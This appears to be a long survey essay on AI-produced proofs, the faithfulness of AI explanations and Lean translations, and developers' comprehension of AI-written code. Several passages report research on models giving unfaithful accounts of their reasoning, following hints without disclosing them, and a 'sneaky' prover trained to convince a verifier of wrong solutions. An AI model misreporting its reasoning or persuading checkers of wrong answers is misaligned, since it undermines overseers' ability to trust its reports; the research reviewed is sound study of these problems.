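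Masullo's draft was written for people, but an expert spent months on it without finding the step where the proof fails. Alpöge's files were correct but unreadable. A convincing exposition, whether by a person or an AI, is therefore weak evidence that a proof is right. Readability still matters, because Masullo's readers could find out what the argument was and where it failed.

### Mining OpenAI's October release

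Most machine-produced proofs get far less attention than the Riemann proof, which had the attention of the whole profession. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. McBurnett downloaded those and checked that they were consistent, adding "not that I understood any of them". Most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. So many of these proofs have no author who remembers the false starts and can say which step was hard. Quanta also mentions a "shepherd's group" of eminent physicists who have been vetting OpenAI's work.

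In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to try to find what was worth learning in the release. He looked for "instruments", his term for new lemmas, constructions or proof mechanisms that might be useful elsewhere. An instrument can be valuable even if nobody cares about the theorem it came from, and it may still be valid if the rest of the proof turns out to be wrong.

Xie chose 38 of the 372 families, and an AI system read each one separately, using the manuscript, any Lean files, and the shortened reasoning record where OpenAI had released one. In each family it usually picked out up to three candidate devices, followed each through the proof, and searched the literature for the most similar devices. It then graded each device as new, a new combination of known parts, an incremental refinement, or unclear. Each entry also lists caveats and the other results the proof depends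 on. Some of the manuscripts run to 200 pages, so a specialist might well welcome a short entry that points to the central lemma.

The most common pattern was applying an old method to a new problem. For example, a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points helped settle a question about an infinite group. Another pattern was proving that something exists without constructing it. One manuscript shows that two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in roughly n^2.25 steps, but it doesn't give a method for doing so. Xie also found techniques that the AI had apparently rediscovered without citing the people who had them first.

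Xie went on to reuse one of the instruments, the "signed restriction lemma", which came from a manuscript on circuits. A circuit here is a network of AND and OR gates in a fixed number of layers, D, that computes a yes/no function of n bits. Roughly, the lemma limits how closely a circuit can match the function by comparing it with weighted sums of simple formulas, where some of the weights are negative. OpenAI's manuscript used it for circuits with three layers. Xie combined it with standard techniques to obtain, for every fixed D of three or more and all large enough n,

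number of gates ≥ 2^E, where E = c × (n log n ÷ log log n)^(1/(D − 1))

Here c is a positive constant that depends on D. With three layers, E grows slightly faster than the square root of n, and with four layers, slightly faster than the cube root. OpenAI's manuscript used the same function.

Xie leaves the proof of this bound to a separate paper. If that proof holds up, the bound shows that an instrument can be useful outside the proof it came from, which a favourable description could not show. The bound is weaker evidence that anyone understands the lemma, because a person can apply a lemma knowing only its statement.

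Xie acknowledges several limits. The 38 families are the prominent ones, so they may contain more good ideas than the rest. He did not compile any of the Lean files or verify the proofs as a whole. A grade of "new" means only that the AI found no precedent, so an old idea could be graded new if the AI missed an obscure paper. For some families, it relied on its existing knowledge instead of a fresh search. A later review corrected some theorem statements, hypotheses and counts, so the first readings evidently contained mistakes. Xie also found devices inside proofs but no new theory that could reorganise a field.

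### Does an unexplained proof count?

Tao considers a proof incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even if Lean has accepted it. He suggests that authors publish a result only if they can convincingly show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work.

Tao's own description of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's work on fluid equations, which Buckmaster had explained to him by telephone, is a good example of what such a talk might convey. Tao (2026) explains on Mastodon that one builds the solution in rounds, each time adding a small, localised ripple much finer than what is already there. The existing flow amplifies the new ripple exponentially until it takes over, just in time for the next round, while the ripple hardly affects the larger flow. AI had contributed a lot to the original arguments, and the authors had spent weeks reworking them. Nobody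 has yet described the central estimate of the Riemann proof so simply.

On the day Alpöge released that proof, Tao (2026) listed three new results, from most to least digested, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first was a readable proof, also checked in Lean, that an idealised fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force, and the last was the Riemann proof.

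Tao's rule would work badly if it also covered posting a proof online. Sernau, Rubinstein and Naskręcki could start their work only because Alpöge had released files that nobody could yet explain. The rule makes more sense for journals, where a delay does less harm and acceptance implies that someone has understood the work. Someone other than the author might also give the talk. If Thorne or another number theorist can take an expert audience through the whole argument, there seems to be little reason to require the same of Alpöge.

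De Toffoli and Duede go further. By their definition, a certificate that nobody can follow is not yet a proof. This is partly a dispute about a word, since they and Tao agree on what the Lean files lack, and everyone can agree that the theorem is true. The word matters more when people hand out credit or decide whether a problem is finished. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Professional Go players improved after engines overtook them, which is encouraging, but mathematicians have no engine to rate their ideas.

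Other mathematicians expect understanding to follow eventually. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand and thought that distilling its ideas would take years. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds mathematicians generally positive, though they recognise that their daily work will change. The first two weeks of work on the Riemann proof support the expectation that understanding will follow, but only for a problem that everyone cares about, because lectures on the other 372 families will not each draw hundreds of people.

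Fewer people may also work on a problem once it has been solved. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that an answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work. Much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it, and if AI provides the answer without those ideas, fewer people have a reason to look for them.

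Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations". A new and compelling explanation would help a mathematician's career much as solving an open problem has until now. For this to work, judges would have to recognise a good explanation, which is harder than recognising a proof. They could check whether other mathematicians have used the explanation.

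The last group thinks AI will soon do most of the explaining. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Pavel Etingof, a part-time consultant to Anthropic, and the historian Slava Gerovitch, who imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-found mathematics while people interpret it. AI drafted most of the Riemann guides, doing in days what would have taken a person months. But the guides are still incomplete at the hardest point, and nobody has tested how well readers understand them. One could give number theorists a week with Adriazola's 73 pages, then take the text away and ask which steps would fail for a different family of functions. Axiom's extension would supply some of the correct answers.

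## Checking that an explanation matches what it explains

An AI-written guide to a proof may be easy to follow but present a different argument from the one Lean checked. An explanation is faithful if it matches what it claims to explain, which may be a result, the rule a model follows, or how the model reached a particular answer.

Suppose someone asks a language model to square 35 and explain its answer, and it correctly answers 1225. An explanation that 35² equals 30² + 5² misdescribes the result, because that sum is 925. An explanation that the model squares every number ending in 5 by multiplying the leading digits by the next number up and appending 25 misdescribes its rule if the model gets 1,115² wrong. An explanation that the model multiplied 3 by 4 misdescribes its process if it had memorised 1225.

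A false story about what happened inside the model does little harm to someone learning the trick, because the algebra behind the trick is true either way and the learner can check it. Mathematicians also tidy their proofs before publishing, so readers seldom learn how the author found them.

A false account of a decision rule has no such independent value, because an account of a rule is true only if it matches the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's model refuses loans that are large for the applicant's income, but its explanation is that it refuses people with low incomes. Refusing low earners might be a sensible policy, but an applicant who relies on this explanation will not think to ask for a smaller loan. A wrong rule still predicts well if it usually agrees with the real one, but it is useful only in the cases where the two agree, and people often want an explanation because their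 case is unusual.

How a model reached an answer matters when people use that to decide how far to trust its next one. A model that has memorised that 35² is 1,225 may fail on 1,115², whereas one that uses the trick for squaring numbers ending in 5 probably won't.

### Formal and informal statements

AI systems now translate many theorems into Lean, and a translation can lose the meaning entirely. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five translations in the first run were empty files, which Lean accepts because they contain no errors. After the researchers ruled out empty files, the system defined "congruent number" as just the word True. A later attempt defined the term correctly but left out the theorem.

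Some changes are harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set (for example, the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) reaches a maximum. That is, there is an x in the set such that, for every y in the set, f(x) is at least f(y). If a translator swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", the theorem becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(x) is at least f(y)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. In a pilot study, 19% of AI translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

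Lean's conventions can also mislead a translator. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) attributes 103 translation errors, about 35% of those it classified, to how Lean represents numbers and operations. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested how faithfully AI translates 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean in *Beyond Compilation* (2026). They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. One agent, based on GPT-5.2, could revise its code after seeing Lean's error messages. Lean accepted its translations of 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the 227 also passed the judges' test. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the judges' 67 rejections. Lean's feedback greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted,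 but nearly half of that increase failed the judges' test.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5 on a single attempt, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 attributed only 4 of the new models' 54 rejections to translation errors, though Opus 5.5 was judging some of its own work. The review did not cover the accepted translations, but the new models probably mistranslate textbook statements only rarely.

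Research papers are harder because they introduce their own definitions. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Lean accepted nearly all the translations, but only 57–62% were faithful. The system ran on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the models may partly explain the weaker results.

### Formal and informal proofs

Even if the statement is right, the proof in the Lean files may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a small theorem:

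x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

Their deliberately wrong proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but this product is −1. The correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)², which cannot be negative when x is at least −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the wrong proof in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

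When an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing in that process keeps the code close to the prose. An error in the prose even makes it more likely that the code will use a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean files and described two mismatches. One is in a lemma that bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the derivatives of a second function. The written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the second function, but the closest Lean version needs m + 5, so Lean checked a weaker lemma.

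The other mismatch is in an estimate used to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities in a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof doesn't use a published theorem that the written proof cites.

Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other proof, though they do not claim it is wrong. They also suggest that a Lean translation may give no confidence at all in the original argument. This seems too strong for the Navier–Stokes proof, because a serious gap in the lemma about derivatives would probably have forced a bigger change than one extra derivative.

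They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text might define a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution, and no program can decide in general whether such an n exists. The proof doesn't establish how often translators fail on ordinary papers.

A formal proof that differs from the written one can also be an improvement. Where a written proof chose the larger of two numbers A and B, Chen's system might use A + B + 1, which makes the later inequalities easier for Lean. If the formal proof turns out to be simpler, an AI translator could write new prose from the Lean files instead of keeping the old version.

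### Checking the translation

Someone can check a Lean statement by translating it back into words and comparing the result with the original. The translator should not see the original first, because a person or model that recognises a famous theorem may just write down the familiar version. The swapped version of the maximum theorem would translate to "for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large", and most readers would notice that this is trivial.

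Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation can go wrong in the same ways as the first. A person can compare the two by hand when the statement is short, as with the twenty-odd lines for the Riemann hypothesis. For a whole library, people tend to have AI do the comparison too. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as translated, but a critic quoted by Bastounis and colleagues looked through that book and could not find one without a fatal error.

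Readers should also check the definitions, since a wrong definition can have a familiar name. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6, so 6 is congruent, but 1 is not. A reader can try a Lean definition on both numbers. If the definition is just the word True, it will wrongly count 1 as congruent. Empty cases are also worth trying, because Lean's library gives 0 as the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers, where a textbook would leave it undefined.

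For a written proof, a second reader can try to rebuild a lemma from the prose alone. Take the Navier–Stokes lemma about derivatives. The second function is a sum of waves, and each wave has a frequency k, which is a point on a two-dimensional grid. If the function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the height of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4). Computing the first function from it multiplies each height by at most a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to a constant times |k|^m. Apart from constants, each wave then contributes at most

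|k| × |k|^m ÷ |k|^(m+4) = 1/|k|³

The number of grid points at distance about r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. With m + 3 derivatives, the total would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. A reader who follows this calculation has confirmed the written lemma, assuming the bound on the factor |k|, and also knows why this argument needs four extra derivatives.

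Some proofs allow a numerical check. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) programmed the central construction of a human proof about heat conduction in a disordered chain of quantum spins and ran it on chains of up to 32 spins. For the weakest interactions they tried, the construction succeeded between a million and ten million times more often than the proof guarantees. This is separate evidence for the argument, and it shows how cautious the proof's estimates are. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest similar checks for AI-generated proofs, including those that AI has also formalised.

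### Predicting a changed decision

Anyone who can run a model can check an explanation of its rule, although Lean can't. In an intervention test, the tester changes the input, uses the explanation to predict what the model will do, and then runs the model to check the prediction. This tests whether the explanation is right, whereas a transfer test measures what a person has learned.

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant who earns £28,000, has been in the same job for two years and wants to borrow £10,000. Its explanation is that it refuses anyone earning less than £30,000 and accepts everyone else. A tester changes the application in ten ways, with these invented results:

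| Change | Prediction | Model's decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £20,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Income £29,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Income £31,000 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Income £35,000 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Loan £5,000 | Refuse | Accept | No |
| Loan £9,000 | Refuse | Accept | No |
| Loan £12,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Income £45,000, loan £20,000 | Accept | Refuse | No |
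| Five years in the job | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Different home town | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |

The explanation led to seven correct predictions out of ten, but a tester who always predicted a refusal would have got six right without it, because the model refused six of the applications. All three errors were among the four applications with a different loan, while the predictions for the four changes to income alone were all correct.

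The model's real rule is to refuse any loan above a third of the applicant's income, which fits all ten decisions. A tester who guessed this rule from the table would need to try it on new applications, because the guess came from these ten. A tester who changed only the income would have given the wrong explanation a perfect score. Chess explanations that fit the given positions but fail on similar ones have the same weakness.

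A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers have to run each version repeatedly. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case where Gemma, a language model, misread a line of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. An AI agent carried out the investigation, which cost roughly $1–2 for each behaviour.

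The same researchers tested whether tools that read a model's activations could replace such experiments. They gave an AI predictor three of these tools, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the detail that mattered and the behaviour, but they almost never picked up that the detail caused the behaviour.

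Models' own explanations contain some information about their rules. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations by two small Qwen models made AI predictors more accurate. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5% for one model and from 66.2% to 71.5% for the other, so the explanations removed about 11% and 16% of the predictors' errors.

### What models report about their own reasoning

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

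Claude's explanation would be good for teaching addition, but it would be a poor guide to Claude's mistakes. Someone who believed it might expect errors mainly in sums that need a carry, but a bad estimate could make any sum wrong.

Claude's account was more accurate when it had to find the square root of 0.64. Its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its activations. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have calculated the value, but they found no evidence of a calculation. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

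Researchers can test an account of a model's reasoning by changing the model's activations. Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento, so the state was a step in its reasoning. But analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so not finding a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the square root.

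An easier test is to add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint probably caused the switch, a complete account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

Models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled the reasoning of three models many times for each question. Among 16 samples that followed the professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. If every sample were equally likely to mention the hint, a 90% chance over 16 samples would correspond to about a 13% chance for a single sample, and 50% to about 4%. Taking more samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was given through black squares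 or metadata.

The paper argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is reasonable if the rest of the account is true, but a reader who wants to know what decided the answer will still be misled.

Models that reason at length before answering may explain their answers more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Good results with hints also may not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on benchmark questions without them.

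An AI-written account of how an AI found a proof deserves similar caution. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the history of nine large Lean projects and asked three AI agents to take the next step at each point. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the agents modified contained an explicitly marked gap, compared with 19% of those that people modified. The agents also tended to avoid the densely connected middle of a proof. Little of this is visible in a finished Lean file, so an AI translator that reconstructs the discovery from the file could easily invent a more human account.

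### Rewarding text that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier model judged whether they were correct. The large model earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong ones that did so when it played a "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process for several rounds.

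To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the large model only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. With the verifier, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge after training as before, and the model solved many more problems. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

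The clearer solutions were less often correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

The method also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. A verifier with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one of equal size led to solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed these problems. If they are right that a verifier can be too weak, the method may fail for results far beyond what people can check, though nobody knows where people would fall on this scale.

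Kim and Lee avoided the tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their own version of Kirchner's method, which used one model for both jobs, got 22.3%. However, they used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

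Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is completely different. This is acceptable for a mathematics problem because readers can check the new argument itself. It would not be acceptable for the lender's model, because an explanation can give the right decision for one applicant and still describe the wrong rule.

Both methods train the model that writes the text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead considers a person reviewing a fixed model's answer, and allows for reviewer mistakes. These matter because wrong explanations can be persuasive, as experiments with AI recommendations have also found. Tests of whether a clearer style helps people check answers should therefore include wrong answers written in that style.

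## Keeping an understanding of code that AI wrote

People keep changing a program for as long as they use it, whereas nobody has to touch a proof again once Lean has accepted it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. With one engineer in charge, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once and finished in 11 days, adding about a million lines at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need roughly a working year just to read the new lines.

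Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other safeguards. The translation kept the structure of the original, so that people who knew the Zig version could find their way around the Rust one. Before starting, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece; they saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. When the same fault kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

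Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this account is not neutral. But the port is in use. Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in a personal copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The port passed all of Bun's roughly 60,000 tests but still broke 19 things that had worked before. One error came from a line that both checked a value and added a file to a list. A Zig program always runs such a line, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the released program, so the released program no longer added the file. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, and the fault did not appear in the version developers use for testing.

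Someone has to understand the code to repair a fault like this, or at least to judge whether an AI's repair is right. Developers also need to understand a program to add features and to hand it over to colleagues. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) add in *(Im)Paired Programming* that people may have to work without AI during an outage or on confidential projects, and that understanding the code helps them stop disasters such as an agent deleting a database. Bun's developers could carry over much of what they knew about the old code, but most programs that AI writes from scratch have no older version that anyone understood.

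### Understanding one's own program

Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on the language model GPT-4.1. The students had up to 50 minutes and did not know that a test would follow.

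They then answered 12 questions about their own code, with only the relevant snippets in view.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get half of the snippet questions right, so the students who used the agent could barely recognise their own code. They were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for. However, they did about as well as the others at predicting the effect of a change, which is the closest of the four to understanding as an ability. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy to separate the groups. The comparison also has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so a considerable loss is still possible.

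Next, the students had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. Everyone now used the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects roughly cancelled out. In a statistical model, the agent group's better starting code raised their results by about 18 percentage points, and their poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. The experiment did not assign comprehension at random, so the 20-point figure may partly reflect other differences between the students.

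Most students would still choose the agent. Even those who had used the chatbot rated their preference for it in future tasks at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the agent. Students who rated their own understanding higher also tended to score higher, so they were not simply misjudging how much they understood, and some didn't think understanding was worth the effort.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared generated and self-written code using the same participants for both. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The experimenter then planted errors in the programs for all three tasks, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find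 them.

| Code | Errors found | Average time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

Working with the AI evidently left people with some understanding of the code, since they did much better on it than on code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is smaller, at about 33 seconds against 42, and only just statistically significant.

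The AI also saved time overall in this experiment. Programming took 14.5 minutes with it and 24.7 minutes without, while the search for errors took only half a minute longer. But on average, people missed about 0.8 of the four errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with about 0.5 in their own. Whether saving ten minutes is worth the extra missed errors depends on what the program does. A wrong sign in a payroll program could do much more harm than a wrong colour on a website.

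The advantage of self-written code came partly from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Since they searched within the same session, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage would remain after a month, when people have forgotten the details of both.

### Changing an existing program

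Developers often have to change programs that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a 3,818-line part of a sports website and asked them to add two features. The students added the first on their own and the second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type and answers questions in a chat. After adding each feature, they took a test on how the website's code worked.

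With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated checks, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their comprehension score was 48% with Copilot and 52% without it. With so few participants, this difference in comprehension could easily be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger.

Everyone did the first task without Copilot, so they already knew the website by the second. This familiarity should have raised their second comprehension score, which makes the lack of improvement more striking, as Qiao and colleagues point out. But it could also explain some of the gain in speed.

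One student passed all 13 checks with Copilot but had one of the lower comprehension scores. The student reported copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, which was correct. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished feature would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Learning a new library

A developer may understand one program well without being able to write the next. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how developers learn the skills to write new programs, using 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

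The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. That is a difference of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 SD, though the paper reports it as 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved Trio itself. For example, if a programmer leaves out the word "await" before calling a function that has to wait for something, Python creates the job but never runs it, and prints a warning. People who work out what caused the warning have learned one of the ideas in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin therefore suggest that the group without AI learned more because they had to resolve more errors themselves. This is plausible,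 but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
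| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The control group averaged about 65%, so the seven people who asked only about concepts did as well as people without AI. This doesn't show that everyone should use AI this way, because these people chose their own style, and better programmers may ask better questions. The 86% comes from only two people. Anthropic's own summary of the study says that it doesn't establish a causal link between the styles and the scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* similarly notes that such trials randomize which tool people get but not how they think while using it.

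### Why the results differ

The experiments agree that AI help did not improve understanding, but the size of the loss varies a great deal.

| Study | Main test | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Purpose of one's own code | 63% | 86% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new library | about 50% | about 65% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Errors found in one's own code | 80% | 88.5% |
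| Qiao and colleagues | Questions about existing code | 48% | 52% |

Qiao's students probably had less understanding to lose because they were adding a feature to a large existing program. People who do that may never look at most of the code, with or without AI, whereas people who write a program themselves learn much of it by deciding what each part does. The students could not have learned 3,818 lines well in half an hour, and their scores were low in both conditions.

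People also had more work to do with Oertel's chat than with Balepur's agent. The agent edited the files itself, while chat users had to fit the answers into their own program. The chat model also consistently failed one of the three tasks on the first attempt when it had only the task description, and correcting its answer would have forced people to look at the code. This difference in work could help explain why the loss was larger with the agent, though the two studies also used different tests.

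Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had at least seven years of experience, and the control group did better at every experience level. Skill in the relevant languages helped more. In Balepur's study, students who had done well on a preliminary quiz about web programming understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. But the agent let weaker students hand in equally good websites, so the quality of the code no longer showed who understood it.

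How much a loss matters depends on what people need to know. Someone who maintains one shop's billing software mainly needs to understand that program. A junior developer also needs skills that carry over to other programs, and only Shen and Tamkin tested those skills directly.

At least three of the four studies used models much weaker than the one that ported Bun. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so people step in less often but also have fewer errors to learn from. Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's code might also be easier to follow because it is closer to what people expect. They also describe a study by Alakmeh and colleagues of 21 people, which found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, although the developers who let the AI lead did well only while they had it. All four experiments in the table tested people within hours, so none can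 show what happens to a developer who works with an agent every day for a year.

### Reviewing generated code

None of these studies assigned some people to review code in a particular way and compared them with others. Three of the five habits below have some support from correlations, and the other two are only proposals.

One proposed practice is to predict what a change will do before reading it. Suppose the shop owner with the £5 coupons asks a coding agent to make delivery free on orders of £50 or more. Before opening the change, the owner writes down that a £52 basket with a coupon should get free delivery. The new program charges for delivery because it subtracts the coupon first, leaving £47. The automated tests may all pass, since nobody thought to test a coupon on an order just above £50. The owner has found either a mistake in the code or an unsettled question about the rule.

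**Asking why as well as what may help (correlation).** Shen and Tamkin's participants who asked for explanations or about concepts scored well, but a general request may not help much. In Balepur's study, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code, for example the whole project, averaged 64% on the comprehension questions. The nine who worked out some of the technical details themselves and included them in their requests averaged 74%. The owner might ask why the delivery check comes after the coupon. The agent could invent a reason, so it is worth also asking what would happen if the order changed, then running the program to see.

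**Keeping changes small (correlation).** Seven of Oertel's participants said they had started asking for less code at a time so they could follow it. Balepur's agent users understood their programs better when the programs were shorter and when the code had fewer comments. Small changes don't suit every job. Sumner translated Bun all at once because a gradual translation would have needed a lot of temporary code to connect the two halves. The trial on three files still gave people something short enough to check closely before Claude applied the same rules everywhere.

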